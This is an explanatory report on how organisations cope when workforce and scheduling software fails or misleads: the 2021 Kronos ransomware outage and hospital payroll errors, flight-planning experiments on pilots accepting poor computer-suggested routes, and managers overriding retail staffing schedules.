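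Even a limit on the number of approvals would have reduced the damage in 2022. Suppose pilots normally drop 20 trips a night, and the 2,000 drops came in evenly over eight hours. A system that paused after 200 approvals, ten times the usual number, would have stopped after 48 minutes, with 1,800 of the trips still assigned. Someone would then have had to find out whether there was a good reason for so many drops. After the 2017 failure, a commenter on the forum asked why American had no "very simple, basic gross error check". The 2022 failure suggests that the airline still lacked an effective one.

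A total would have been less useful to Comair because nobody knew which number was dangerous, but a daily count would have shown the airline passing 30,000 transactions that month, more than in any earlier month of the year. If schedulers entered the storm's changes at a steady rate, the airline passed 30,000 almost a day before the shutdown. The count would have given managers a reason to call SBS and prepare their paper records, even though they would not have known that the program was about to stop.

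Comair could have found the limit by testing. If it had entered 40,000 invented changes into a copy of TRACK, the copy would have stopped at 32,000. CIO recommends testing the capacity of old systems at least once a year.

After the failure, Comair split the program into one part for pilots and another for flight attendants, each with its own limit of 32,000 transactions a month, and began producing a daily report of the month's total. SBS warned the seven other airlines that used the same version. It told the inspector general that none was likely to reach the limit because they had fewer flights. British Airways, for example, had 38% fewer departures than Comair that December. If its transactions were also 38% lower than Comair's, it would have made about 16,000 in an ordinary month, half the limit.

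Checks on totals miss errors that leave the total unchanged. If a system assigns a captain to an aircraft they are not licensed to fly, the number of captains is still correct, so only a check of that assignment will find the mistake.

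## The Kronos outage of December 2021: employers without their workforce software

In December 2021, an attack on Kronos Private Cloud, a service of the workforce-software company Ultimate Kronos Group (UKG), left about 2,000 employers without the software that recorded their employees' hours. The hospitals among them had to stay open without it for weeks, whereas Comair had been unable to run its airline from its paper backup of crew data for even a day. UKG noticed unusual activity on the service late on Saturday, December 11, and found ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays.

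### What the attack took away

UKG ran Workforce Central, TeleStaff, Healthcare Extensions and Banking Scheduling Solutions for its customers on the Private Cloud, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware hits HR solutions provider Kronos, locking customers out of vital services*. Employers used these programs to organize shifts, track vacation, and calculate pay and bonuses. SHRM's *UKG Hack Disrupts Scheduling and Payroll for Thousands of Employers* reports that the 2,000 customers included hospitals, government agencies, universities, and fire and police departments. UKG warned them that repairs might take several weeks and recommended that they use other continuity plans, according to the American Hospital Association's December 13 notice to hospitals, *H-ISAC TLP White* (2021).

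Employers also lost records of hours that people had already worked. St. Charles Health System in Oregon had no timecard data from November 28 onward, almost two weeks before the attack. Its pay period probably began that day, as it did at the University of California, Santa Barbara. That period ended on December 11, so the attack came just as employers were about to use two weeks of records.

Sources disagree about how long the outage lasted. Bloomberg Law's *Kronos $6 Million Breach Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2023) puts it at nearly a month. UKG said on its website that all customers had their systems back by January 22, six weeks after the attack, according to The Bulletin's *St. Charles Health System nurses sign petition urging third party audit* (2022). Some employers took even longer to produce a correct payroll.

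### Eight paydays at UMass Memorial

UMass Memorial Health, one of the largest health systems in Massachusetts, pays more than 16,000 people every week. Before the attack, employees clocked in on site or through an app, Kronos collected the times, UMass made adjustments, and a separate system issued the payments. That system still worked after the attack, so UMass could pay people but did not know how much it owed them. Its chief financial officer, Sergio Melgar, described the following weeks in an HR Dive interview published on Cybersecurity Dive.

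Melgar learned on Sunday, December 12, that Kronos was down. Wages for the week that had just ended were due on Thursday. UMass copied its last finished payroll, adjusted it for people who had joined or left, and paid everyone on that basis. It asked employees to keep recording their hours in any way they could, including on paper, so it could correct their pay later.

On January 4, SHARE, a union for some UMass employees, wrote that staff had reported more than 11,000 paycheck errors. By then UMass had issued roughly 48,000 paychecks over three paydays. If each error was on a different paycheck, more than a fifth of the paychecks were wrong, and there may have been other errors that employees didn't report.

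Copying an old payroll caused errors even for salaried staff, whose pay should have been the easiest to repeat. Some had worked only part of the week that UMass copied, so they were underpaid when they later worked a full week. Others took vacation over the holidays, and UMass could subtract that time from the wrong leave balance.

UMass went back to Kronos for its payroll on January 27 but still found discrepancies. Melgar considered the February 3 payroll, the eighth since the attack, the first "clean" one. Melgar was fairly confident that UMass had been among the first ten customers to get their systems back, "not fully, but at least in a usable format." If so, many employers probably needed longer.

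### Estimating pay without hours

Other hospitals repeated earlier paychecks. More than 250 nurses at Community Medical Center in Missoula, Montana, missed out on pay after the hospital reissued a paycheck from early December, according to NPR's *Hackers disrupt payroll for thousands of employers*. An early December paycheck could not include overtime and holiday pay earned at Christmas.

Baptist Health in Jacksonville, Florida, combined scheduled hours with average pay from earlier periods, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems overpaid staff, and they want the money back* reports. An average is a better guess than a single copied week, though only a little better. Suppose a nurse's hours vary from week to week around a steady average, independently, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of σ. The typical error of each estimate is then:

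```
copy one earlier week:             σ · √2
average of k earlier weeks:        σ · √(1 + 1/k)
```

If σ is six hours, copying one week gives a typical error of 8.5 hours. Averaging six weeks reduces it to 6.5 hours, but averaging more weeks can't bring it below six, because past hours don't include what the nurse did this week. Scheduled hours contain some of that information, but they miss swaps, sick days and extra shifts.

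These errors nearly cancel out in the total. For 1,000 such nurses who average 36 hours, the total of a copied payroll would typically be off by less than 1%, so a finance department that looked only at the total would see little wrong. Errors from holidays don't cancel out this way, because holidays push many people's pay in the same direction.

St. Charles based pay on the hours that employees reported themselves, which should have been more accurate than any average. But KTVZ's *Timecard provider outage has St. Charles calling on workers to repay* (2022) reports that the hospital later calculated it had overpaid 2,358 people, about half of its 4,500 employees, by a total of about $2 million. It had underpaid others and spent several months compensating them before it asked for the overpayments back.

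Employees wanted to see how St. Charles had calculated the figures. One nurse, Megan Bovi, told KTVZ that a manager had handed over a sticky note listing a $2,900 debt, with no records to support it. The Oregon Nurses Association called the demands illegal, which St. Charles denied, and hundreds of workers signed a petition refusing to pay without an independent audit. St. Charles dropped the demand shortly before its deadline (KTVZ's *St. Charles drops worker repayment demand for $2 million in overpayments*). By then more than 100 people had repaid. The interim chief executive, Steve Gordon, conceded that the episode had exposed problems with "timecard practices and accountability" (Becker's Hospital Review's *St. Charles no longer seeks repayment from overpaid employees*). The hospital's $2 million figure may also be unreliable, because it depended on reconstructed timecards.

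### The lawsuits

Employees sued UKG, and they sued their employers over late or missing wages. UMass agreed to pay $1.2 million, including legal fees, with an average award of nearly $375, according to HR Dive. Court papers in that case describe a "payment freeze" of several days for hourly workers, which does not appear in Melgar's account.

Ascension Health and Sacred Heart Health System in Florida agreed to a larger settlement of $19.7 million. But SC Media's *After Kronos fallout, Ascension hospital settles wage dispute lawsuit for $19.7M* shows that only $3.74 million of it concerned the outage, and that each employee in that group would receive $40 as extra compensation for the delay in their wages. Most of the rest was for other unpaid overtime. The plaintiffs had accused the hospitals of copying old paystubs during the outage without counting the hours people worked. The hospitals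 denied liability and produced evidence that they had paid all the missing wages in the first pay period after they regained access to Kronos.

UKG faced claims of negligence, breach of contract and violations of privacy law. To settle them, it agreed to pay up to $6 million and to spend about $1.5 million on its cybersecurity, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Employees could claim up to $1,000 for ordinary losses such as bank fees and up to $7,500 for fraud or identity theft. When a federal judge gave the deal preliminary approval in June 2023, she asked why administering it would cost an estimated $1.2 million. Bloomberg Law reports that neither the plaintiffs nor Kronos had contact information for the people affected.

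Across these settlements, UKG paid for the breach and its side effects and employers paid for the wages, although the settlements did not decide who was at fault. HR Dive concludes that employers are responsible for payroll failures even when a supplier causes them. The U.S. Department of Transportation had similarly reasoned that Comair could not excuse its treatment of passengers by blaming a defect in another company's program.

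### What had moved into the software

The outage is strong evidence that employers depended on Kronos, but no evidence that they deferred to it. Nobody has shown that managers accepted bad schedules from the software, and managers knew that their copied payrolls were wrong. The effects differed from those at Southwest, where staff assigning crews by hand could not keep up and flights stopped. Hospitals kept treating patients, and the missing records later led to wrong pay.

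Much of what employers had lost was knowledge of their own pay rules. Melgar said a UMass employee's pay could depend on the shift, several different overtime thresholds, and bonuses for particular shifts. Kronos stored these rules along with the hours. UMass stayed a customer after the attack. "We have to be," Melgar said, because replacing the system would take about two years. At St. Joseph hospital in Joliet, Illinois, where nurses received partial paychecks, a union representative complained that the hospital used to handle payroll itself and had outsourced it to save money (Shaw Local's *Many nurses at St. Joe’s in Joliet only receiving partial paychecks* (2022)). The union helped nurses work out what the hospital owed them. Three months after the attack, it said vacation and holiday pay were still wrong (Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses at Illinois hospital say payroll woes persist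 months after data breach*).

Much less is known about how employers filled shifts. The Bulletin reported that the attack's effect on scheduling at St. Charles was unclear. Baptist Health used scheduled hours in its estimates, so it must have kept its rosters in some form. A ward that is one nurse short for a night leaves little record, unlike wrong pay, which leads to complaints and lawsuits. Hospitals were also short of staff during that winter's omicron wave, so it would have been hard to tell which gaps the outage had caused.

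### What a manual fallback needs

The most important part of a fallback for pay is a record of each day's hours, because a weekly total is often not enough. For example, an employer that pays time and a half for anything beyond eight hours in a day can't calculate overtime from the weekly total alone.

| | Hours each day | Total hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 40 | $1,200 |
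| Second employee | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 40 | $1,320 |

If the employer has collected only the totals, it can't tell that the second employee is owed another $120. UC Santa Barbara had the same problem when Kronos returned, because it had not collected the daily hours that Kronos needed to calculate overtime. It also had no interface for loading its outage records into the program. The university kept the details in a separate system and told its payroll managers that it would never import them, because doing so would trigger incorrect calculations.

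A good form for recording hours asks for each day's start and end times, the type of shift, and the reason for any absence. Employees need to fill it in from the first day of an outage because memories fade, as lawyers warned in HR Dive's report. The employer also needs a copy of its pay rules that a payroll clerk can apply, recent leave balances, and a tested way to enter the records into the software once it is running again.

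Manual work also needs checking. UCSB warned that staff could make typing errors, forget holiday hours, miscalculate overtime, or change figures by dragging a spreadsheet cell too far. It asked hourly employees to review their own paychecks. At UMass, finance, IT and human resources staff worked side by side in call centers to sort out problems. Corrections can also affect tax records. The University of Utah's *Kronos service outage and impacts* explains that earnings missed in 2021 and received in 2022 counted as 2022 income on the employee's tax form.

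Filling shifts by hand takes different information. When a nurse calls in sick, the manager needs to know who is qualified, who is off, how long they have already worked that week, how to reach them, and the rules on who is offered overtime first. Much of this changes daily, so a copy printed once a year would be almost useless. A copy saved outside the software every night would give the manager a starting point, but someone would then have to update it with each swap and absence, or it would go out of date as Southwest's and Delta's crew records did.

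### Later outages

An employer can lose its workforce software even if the supplier is unharmed. In October 2022, a cyberattack on the hospital chain CommonSpirit Health shut down its Kronos timekeeping, and the chain based its October 21 paychecks on estimates, according to a question-and-answer sheet posted by the union UFCW 3000 (2023). The nurses' union WSNA later told members at one of the chain's Washington state hospitals that the employer was going ahead with collecting overpayments from a 2022 Kronos outage, after three years of attempts to resolve the matter.

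The outages of 2026 were much shorter. On February 20, a fault at a service provider left some customers unable to access Workday, a human resources platform that more than 11,500 organizations use, for about 90 minutes (Dickinson College's *Workday Connectivity Issue* (2026)). Another outage, on May 4, ended the same evening (WashU IT's *Vendor Service Outage* (2026)). Workday failed again on November 13, and some employees could not clock in or out or request time off. Phillips (2026), in *Workday outage means employees across thousands of businesses can't access accounts*, reported that it locked out employees at some 11,500 businesses, but that is Workday's whole customer base, and the company said only that "some" customers had lost service. The outage reportedly began when Workday found a problem while testing its backup systems.

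On October 21, 2026, the human resources company BambooHR took its platform offline for about six hours in the middle of a pay cycle, as a precaution while it fixed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses. Human Resources Director's *Major HR system goes offline* (2026) advised employers with a payday approaching to consider paying manually through the bank, paying a set amount and correcting it later, or rerunning the last approved payroll, as UMass had done in 2021.

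## Flight-planning experiments: what pilots and dispatchers do with a poor recommendation

The failures at airlines and hospitals left little evidence of how readily people accept a bad answer from software. An experiment can measure this by giving some people a poor recommendation and letting others work without one. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) ran such an experiment in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, with airline pilots who had to route flights around storms. When the computer proposed a poor route at the start, four of ten pilots accepted it. One of the ten pilots who had to draw their own routes chose that same route.

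### Three versions of one tool

Thirty pilots from eight major airlines took part, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about half a three-hour session learning the tool, which left a little over 20 minutes for each of four cases. The tool showed a map with the planned route, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. It also calculated fuel and arrival time for any route the pilot was considering.

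The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. In the drawing version, pilots built a route by clicking from one navigational point to the next, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and times. In the on-request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both functions and also displayed, as soon as the case opened, a recommended route chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

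The third case was designed so that the program would recommend a poor route. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had just taken off, with thunderstorms scattered across its path. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. The automatic version proposed an eastern route between two large, severe storms. The gap was open on the forecast map, but summer storms in Texas change quickly and these two could have grown together. The program did not account for this because it treated the forecast as certain. A western route was safer, although the forecast showed moderate turbulence along part of it.

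Researchers call this kind of failure brittleness, meaning that a program works well in the conditions its designers planned for and badly outside them. Every pilot did the cases in the same order, so those using the automatic version saw two sensible suggestions before the poor one.

| Case | Choice counted | Drawing | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer's northern route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
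| 2 | Any northern route, as the computer suggested | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | The poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | A northern route like the computer's | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route, but the counts were four pilots and one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 30% of the time. A study would need about 32 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 10% and 40%.

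The first case is much stronger evidence that suggestions affect choices. Only two pilots in the drawing group picked the computer's route, compared with nine in each of the other groups, and Layton and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce differences like these less than 0.4% of the time. But the computer's route there was reasonable, so the experiment shows that a suggestion changes which route pilots choose, and gives weaker evidence that it leads them to choose bad routes.

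It gives even weaker evidence about timing. Over the four cases, pilots with the automatic version chose what the computer suggested 30 times out of 40, and those who had to ask for a suggestion chose it 26 times. The drawing group made the same choices 14 times. Having a suggestion available mattered more than whether it appeared automatically. Some of the pilots who could ask for a route did so after only a brief look at the weather, so they may not have had much of a plan of their own. No group drew a complete plan before seeing the computer's, which would have been a cleaner test.

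### How a suggestion shapes the check

In the first case, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, all 30 pilots went north of a storm. The ten who drew their own routes had to choose at one point between turning toward Chicago and staying north a while longer. To decide, they zoomed in on the map and saw that the shorter way passed close to the forecast storm. Several wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved, and six of them kept farther away from it.

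Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and judged it fine. They had the same weather data as the others, but nothing in their task led them to look closely at that turn. The researchers had expected suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they too had not noticed that the forecast mattered in this case until they saw what the drawing group did.

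In the third case, by contrast, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes on both sides of the weather in detail, compared with five in the drawing group and three in the on-request group. At least three of the four who accepted the poor route must therefore have examined an alternative first. Several saw the eastern suggestion, worked out a western route, and rejected it because they found moderate turbulence in its last third. They saw no other option, so they took the eastern route. They had ruled out the western route for a single fault without asking whether the forecast around the eastern one might be wrong.

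One of these pilots said afterward that the western route was preferable, but so did a pilot in the drawing group who had chosen the eastern route without any suggestion. The first pilot therefore may not have been deferring to a suggestion against their own judgment.

Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for what the pilots did. The pilots did check the computer's route, but starting from it affected what they looked at and what they compared it with. So the number of alternatives a person examines is a poor measure of how well they checked, just as an override rate is a poor measure of judgment.

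The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground (*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*). Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the usual "safety valve" for brittle software, but they argue that a suggestion made early in a person's thinking can change how that person assesses the situation, as well as how they compare possible solutions. The person then makes the final decision based on an understanding of the problem that came partly from the software.

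A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can weaken a check. Suppose the software proposes a poor plan with probability *p*, and a person judging independently misses a fraction *m* of the poor plans. Suppose also that for a share *s* of the poor plans, seeing the proposal first hides the fault from anyone who checks it. The chance that a poor plan gets through is then:

```
one checker:     p · [s + (1 − s) · m]
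two checkers:    p · [s + (1 − s) · m²]
```

With *p* at 10% and *m* at 20%, the results are:

| Share of faults hidden by the proposal | One checker | Two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.4% |
| Half | 6% | 5.2% |

A second checker removes four-fifths of the errors that the first one missed when the two judge independently, but only about an eighth when the proposal hides half of the faults. Layton and colleagues suggest letting flight crews and dispatchers review each other's proposed routes. By this reasoning, the crew's review would work much better if they studied the weather before seeing the dispatcher's route.

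### Expertise, workload and explanations

Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between the pilots' performance and the amount or type of flying they had done, though 30 people is a small sample for finding one. In their 2010 review of the laboratory research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

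The review also covers complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little, which occurs mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention underlies both problems. This explanation fits the first flight-planning case well, since most of the pilots who got a route from the computer never looked closely at the turn that mattered. It fits the third case less well, because those pilots had only one task and examined an alternative closely.

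The technology in these experiments is now dated. The 1994 tool planned as if its forecast were certain, whereas a planner today can test a route against many possible forecasts. Layton and colleagues also thought it would be infeasible to fully automate this kind of planning for the foreseeable future. Kwon reports in Aerospace America that some airline dispatchers now use AI software that searches weather, congestion and other data faster than a person can. Better software will make fewer poor suggestions, but people may have less practice at spotting those that remain.

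Newer experiments suggest that the problem persists. In the 2026 study of used-car prices by Mishra and colleagues, participants caught only about 39% of the wrong recommendations. The pilots with the automatic version did better, with six of the ten avoiding the poor route. Expertise may be part of the reason, but the pilots also had a map, a fuel calculator and 20 minutes, so we can't tell from this comparison.

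Explanations were not a reliable fix in the car-price study or in Rollwagen and colleagues' test with hospital staff. When the screen showed reasons, the hospital staff looked more at the suggestions and less at the shift plan. Something similar happened to the pilots who judged a finished route on the national map. In both cases, the on-screen help affected where people looked, so they could have missed a fault elsewhere in the plan.

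### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to make people plan for themselves before they see the computer's answer. The drawing group is the closest test of this, although its members never saw a suggestion. They thought more about the weather, but some chose less efficient routes or took longer to plan. In the second case, four of the ten flew south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three pilots in the group had not looked at the wind map. In the third case, one pilot flew east around the whole storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Two others made six attempts before settling on a route, and such delays would matter more in an emergency.

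Pilots who planned unaided could still make the poor choice. The pilot in the drawing group who chose the eastern route built it one leg at a time, always picking the next point that looked farther from a storm, and never compared the whole eastern route with a western one. A tool that prompted the user for a rough plan before showing the optimizer's might keep the benefits of both, but none of the three versions worked that way.

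Another approach is critiquing, in which the person works out an answer and the computer comments on it. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) tested a critiquing system with medical technologists who had to identify antibodies in blood. Those who used it made fewer misdiagnoses over four cases than those who worked without support. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 200,000 trials. This is the strongest result for any of the remedies, but the study compared critiquing with no help at all, so it does not show that critiquing beats a system that simply recommends an answer. Critiquing may also be harder to apply to scheduling, because nobody can draft an airline's full crew schedule by hand for the computer to criticize.

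Layton and colleagues propose showing several options, such as the best route on each side of a storm. Pilots with the on-request version could already get something close to this. If they allowed light turbulence and rain instead of none, the computer proposed the western route instead of the eastern one. Three of the ten still chose the eastern route. A display with both routes side by side might have worked better, because pilots would not have had to think of changing the settings. Layton and colleagues warn, however, that people could fixate on the options shown and miss a better one.

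Alternatives also have to differ enough to be worth comparing. An optimizer's second-cheapest crew schedule might differ from its cheapest only in who works one pair of flights, and would share any faulty assumptions. After a storm, a more useful display might show one plan that keeps most flights going and another that cancels a third of them early.

The pilots who took the eastern route needed to know how uncertain the forecast was. Layton and colleagues suggest, but did not test, an alert when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or a program that withholds such routes. An alert would probably have helped in the Cheyenne case, but brittle software fails mostly in situations its designers did not anticipate, and they cannot write alerts for those.

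*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two kinds of computer support for airline pilots who might have to divert to another airport. One recommends an airport when an emergency occurs, so the pilot reasons backward from the recommendation. The other, called continuous support, makes no recommendations. It helps pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout a normal flight, so they already have a view of their options when something goes wrong. In trials with 32 professional pilots, continuous support helped them think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when they also had recommendations. A similar tool for crew scheduling might show throughout the day which bases are running short of reserves, before anyone needs a recovery plan.

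### From a simulator to a control room

The pilots in these experiments were each deciding about one aircraft and had accurate information about its position. They could draw another route in minutes, so they didn't depend on the computer's suggestion. A crew scheduler in a storm often has no other plan, so the rate at which pilots accept the flight-planning tool's suggestions would be a poor guide to how often schedulers accept bad plans.

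Two further differences suggest that people in a control room would check less than the pilots did. Schedulers and dispatchers handle many problems at once, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under those conditions. Control-room staff also know their software far better than the pilots, who first used the planning tool on the day of the experiment. Southwest's dispatchers, for example, had used Baker for years and had seen it work well.

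But staff in a serious collapse have much clearer signs of trouble than the pilots did. Southwest's schedulers and Delta's managers knew that their crew records were out of date, so they had an obvious reason to doubt the software's answers. The experiments are more relevant to the first day or two of a disruption (roughly December 21 to 23 at Southwest), when plans still look sound and a skeptical dispatcher can still get the information to check them.

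A closer test would replay the records of a real storm for experienced schedulers and include an unworkable plan among the solver's proposals. The experimenters would have to keep adding cancellations while the schedulers worked, and ask some schedulers to make their own plan before seeing the solver's.

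## Store staffing schedules: how often managers override them, and how well

Scheduling software at large retail chains records the changes managers make to its proposed schedules. These records show what people do with a tool they use every week, which a three-hour session with pilots could not. Caleb Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo studied five years of data from a grocery chain with more than 500 stores, where an AI tool forecasts demand and schedules labor. They have revised their paper since 2022, and the newest version is *Human-Algorithm Interactions in Labor Scheduling Decisions* (2026). At first they asked how managers' overrides affect store performance. By April 2024, according to a summary listed by Harvard Business School, they were asking whether head office should let managers override the tool.

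### What a 66% override rate means

Store managers override commercial scheduling systems 66% of the time, according to C5i's *Managing Labor in Retail Stores and Supply Chain*, a consulting firm's account of a webinar with Raman, who advises the firm. They typically do so because of a competitor's promotion or an unexpected change in customer traffic. The account warrants some caution because it also mentions research on "over a trillion shifts", which is more than the whole US workforce would work in 20 years.

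C5i does not explain whether the 66% refers to shifts, days or weekly schedules, and the rate depends heavily on which it counted. If managers changed each shift with a probability of only 1%, independently of the others, a weekly schedule with 108 shifts would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁸) of containing at least one change. The override rate would then be 1% if counted by shift and 66% if counted by weekly schedule.

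How often managers appear to override a schedule also depends on what counts as a change. Kwon and Raman also studied seven retail chains in *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*. In the appendix, they count every time-stamped edit that a manager makes to the AI-generated schedule. An edit can add or delete a shift, change its start or length, or give it a different task. Moving a shift by 15 minutes therefore counts the same as cancelling it. Managers can edit a schedule several times before employees see it, so an indecisive manager may make many edits and end up close to the software's original schedule.

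If the 66% refers to shifts, these managers usually override the software. But if it refers to weekly schedules, they might still accept nearly every shift the software proposes. They probably depend less on scheduling software than an airline's crew schedulers do, because one person can rewrite a store's weekly schedule by hand.

### Whether overriding helps

Kwon's dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), says the grocery study examines how managers can raise labor productivity by overriding the tool, which implies that at least some overrides helped. C5i also says that managers' adjustments add significant value. Neither source gives the size of the gain or distinguishes useful overrides from harmful ones.

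UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Optimizing work schedules* reported in 2015 that the department-store chain Belk had begun combining automated schedules with human overrides, which managers used about half the time. Gross profit rose 2% within a few months. The school's account mentions no comparison stores, so the rise could have come from a good season or another change at Belk.

Measuring the effect of overrides is hard because managers make more of them when something has gone wrong. Suppose a store has 80 ordinary days and 20 disrupted ones, with the following sales per labor hour.

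| | Schedule left alone | Schedule overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | $200 | $200 |
| Disrupted day | $150 | $165 |

In this invented case, an override never does harm, and on a disrupted day it raises sales per labor hour by 10%. The manager overrides the schedule on 8 of the ordinary days and 16 of the disrupted ones. Sales average $177 per labor hour on the days with overrides and $197 on the others. A researcher who compared only these two averages would conclude that overriding cuts productivity by 10%.

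Comparing each store only with itself would not fix this, because each store has both good and bad days. A chain could get a clearer answer by asking managers to leave the schedule alone in randomly chosen weeks. The difference in sales per labor hour between those weeks and the others would show the average effect of letting managers override the schedule. To learn which kinds of override work, the chain would have to restrict one kind at a time, such as adding shifts or changing start times.

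Evidence from forecasting suggests when overrides might help and when they might hurt. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses field data from a large retailer, finds that managers improved forecasts when they overrode the model selectively, where past data were limited or conditions very uncertain. They could make forecasts worse when they were responding to pressure from stakeholders or to badly designed incentives. An override can add information the model lacks, such as a Saturday road closure outside the store, but not if the manager is only raising the forecast to get a bigger staffing budget.

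Frustration can also lead to overrides. According to *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026), managers react more strongly to errors from AI forecasts than to errors from traditional models that perform equally well. This resembles algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms the alternative. Store managers have many chances to see their software make mistakes, because it predicts demand for each part of the day.

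### Wrong forecasts and wrong records

C5i reports that labor forecasts are off by less than 1% over a year but by as much as 50% for a single hour. Both figures can describe the same forecast, since errors in different hours partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the typical percentage error for a total of *n* similar hours is the hourly percentage error divided by √*n*. For a store open 16 hours every day, a typical hourly error of 50% would mean a typical error of 12.5% for a day and about 0.65% for a year.

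| Period | Open hours | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | 50% |
| One week | 112 | 4.7% |
| One year | 5,824 | 0.7% |

Real errors are less regular than this, since C5i gives 50% as an upper limit and a local festival would throw off the forecast for many hours in a row. But the calculation shows how head office and a store manager can disagree about the same software and both be right. A forecast can be excellent in the annual totals that executives look at and still leave the manager with a line at every checkout on a Friday evening.

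Shorter time slots make the problem worse. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School wrote that Starbucks scheduled in 15-minute increments, and that even the most advanced systems were wrong at least as often as right over such short periods. Forecasts have probably improved since 2015, but a schedule that follows a forecast for every quarter-hour still builds in some of its errors, and employees have to arrange their week around those errors.

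The optimizer also relies on records of who can work and how long each task takes. Mistakes in these records lead to bad schedules, as mistakes in crew records do at airlines. *The Impact of Input Inaccuracy on Leveraging AI Tools*, a 2025 working paper by Kwon, Antonio Moreno and Raman, examines this problem. Managers can fix some of these mistakes much more easily than others.

When managers override schedules often, some of the overrides may be clerical corrections that more accurate data would make unnecessary. Suppose a cashier has started evening classes on Tuesdays, but the system still lists the cashier as free. The optimizer assigns the cashier a Tuesday evening shift, and the manager gives it to someone else without updating the cashier's availability. Kwon and Raman describe the tool in their seven chains as a static system that does not learn from overrides, so the same mistake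 can come back every week until somebody updates the record. C5i also notes that inaccurate data forces managers to spend time correcting schedules.

An error in a task time is harder to repair. Suppose the system allows 40 minutes to unpack a pallet, but the job takes an hour. For 12 pallets, it schedules eight hours instead of 12. The manager can't fix this by swapping two people. The store has to add four hours of work, take them from the checkouts, or leave stock in the back room. A manager may learn to add four hours every week, and will then overstaff the store if head office corrects the task time without telling them.

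Managers may not have the budget to add hours, either. The chains that supplied Kwon and Raman's data told them that corporate officers set each store's labor budget several quarters in advance. *Future of grocery store labor* (2024) reports that two or three of the grocers its researchers interviewed set payroll at the same percentage of forecast sales for every store. These grocers considered this simple, and thought most of the work grew in proportion to the number of customers.

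*Setting Retail Staffing Levels* challenges this practice. It found that the effect of extra staff on revenue varies greatly between stores, and that stores with high potential demand were among those with the most to gain. The researchers checked their method in a field test and then across a whole chain for six months. If a store's labor budget is too small, a manager can follow a perfectly optimized schedule and still lose sales, because the optimizer only divides the hours in the budget.

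### The cost of moving people around

Even with accurate forecasts and records, a schedule can serve a store badly if the objective leaves out stability, meaning that employees work similar days and times from week to week. An objective that includes stability could look like this:

```
minimize   m × (staff-hours above or below the forecast need)  +  v × (shifts moved since last week)
```

Here *m* is the cost of each hour of mismatch and *v* is the cost of moving a shift. If the chain leaves out the second term, it effectively sets *v* to zero, and the optimizer will move any number of shifts to get a slightly better fit.

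Suppose last week's schedule would leave six staff-hours of mismatch with the forecast, and removing it would mean moving 12 shifts. If *m*, the cost of each staff-hour of mismatch, is $15, the better fit is worth $90, so moving the shifts is worthwhile only if each move costs less than $7.50. A manager who thinks a move costs more will put the shifts back, and the software will record 12 overrides that made the schedule fit the forecast less well.

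Moving a shift burdens employees, who may have to rearrange childcare or transport, and it can also hurt the store. In another chapter of the dissertation, Kwon and Raman study how inconsistent schedules can increase lateness and absence. They argue that such schedules may match planned staffing to demand more closely while hurting employees' well-being and performance. If a store needs ten people at noon and the schedule assigns exactly ten, one absence leaves it understaffed.

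### The experiment at Gap

Research on whether stable schedules benefit employers is very limited, according to *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity* (2024), which points to a study at the clothing retailer Gap. That study, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, reports a randomized experiment in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago that ran for nine months, from November 2015 to August 2016. Nineteen stores tried new scheduling practices and nine served as controls.

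The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* describes five practices:

- Shifts had fixed start and end times.
- Employees worked the same core shifts from week to week.
- A core group of part-time staff received at least 20 hours a week.
- Stores could get extra staff for times when the researchers' analysis showed they were short.
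- Employees could swap shifts through an app, where managers could also post new shifts or remove ones they didn't need.

Managers in the 19 stores promised a good-faith effort but could choose whether to adopt each practice. Productivity, measured as sales relative to labor, rose 5.1% compared with the control stores. Sales rose 3.3% and labor fell 1.8%. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth puts ordinary productivity growth in retail stores at about 2.5% a year, so the gain equaled roughly two years of normal growth.

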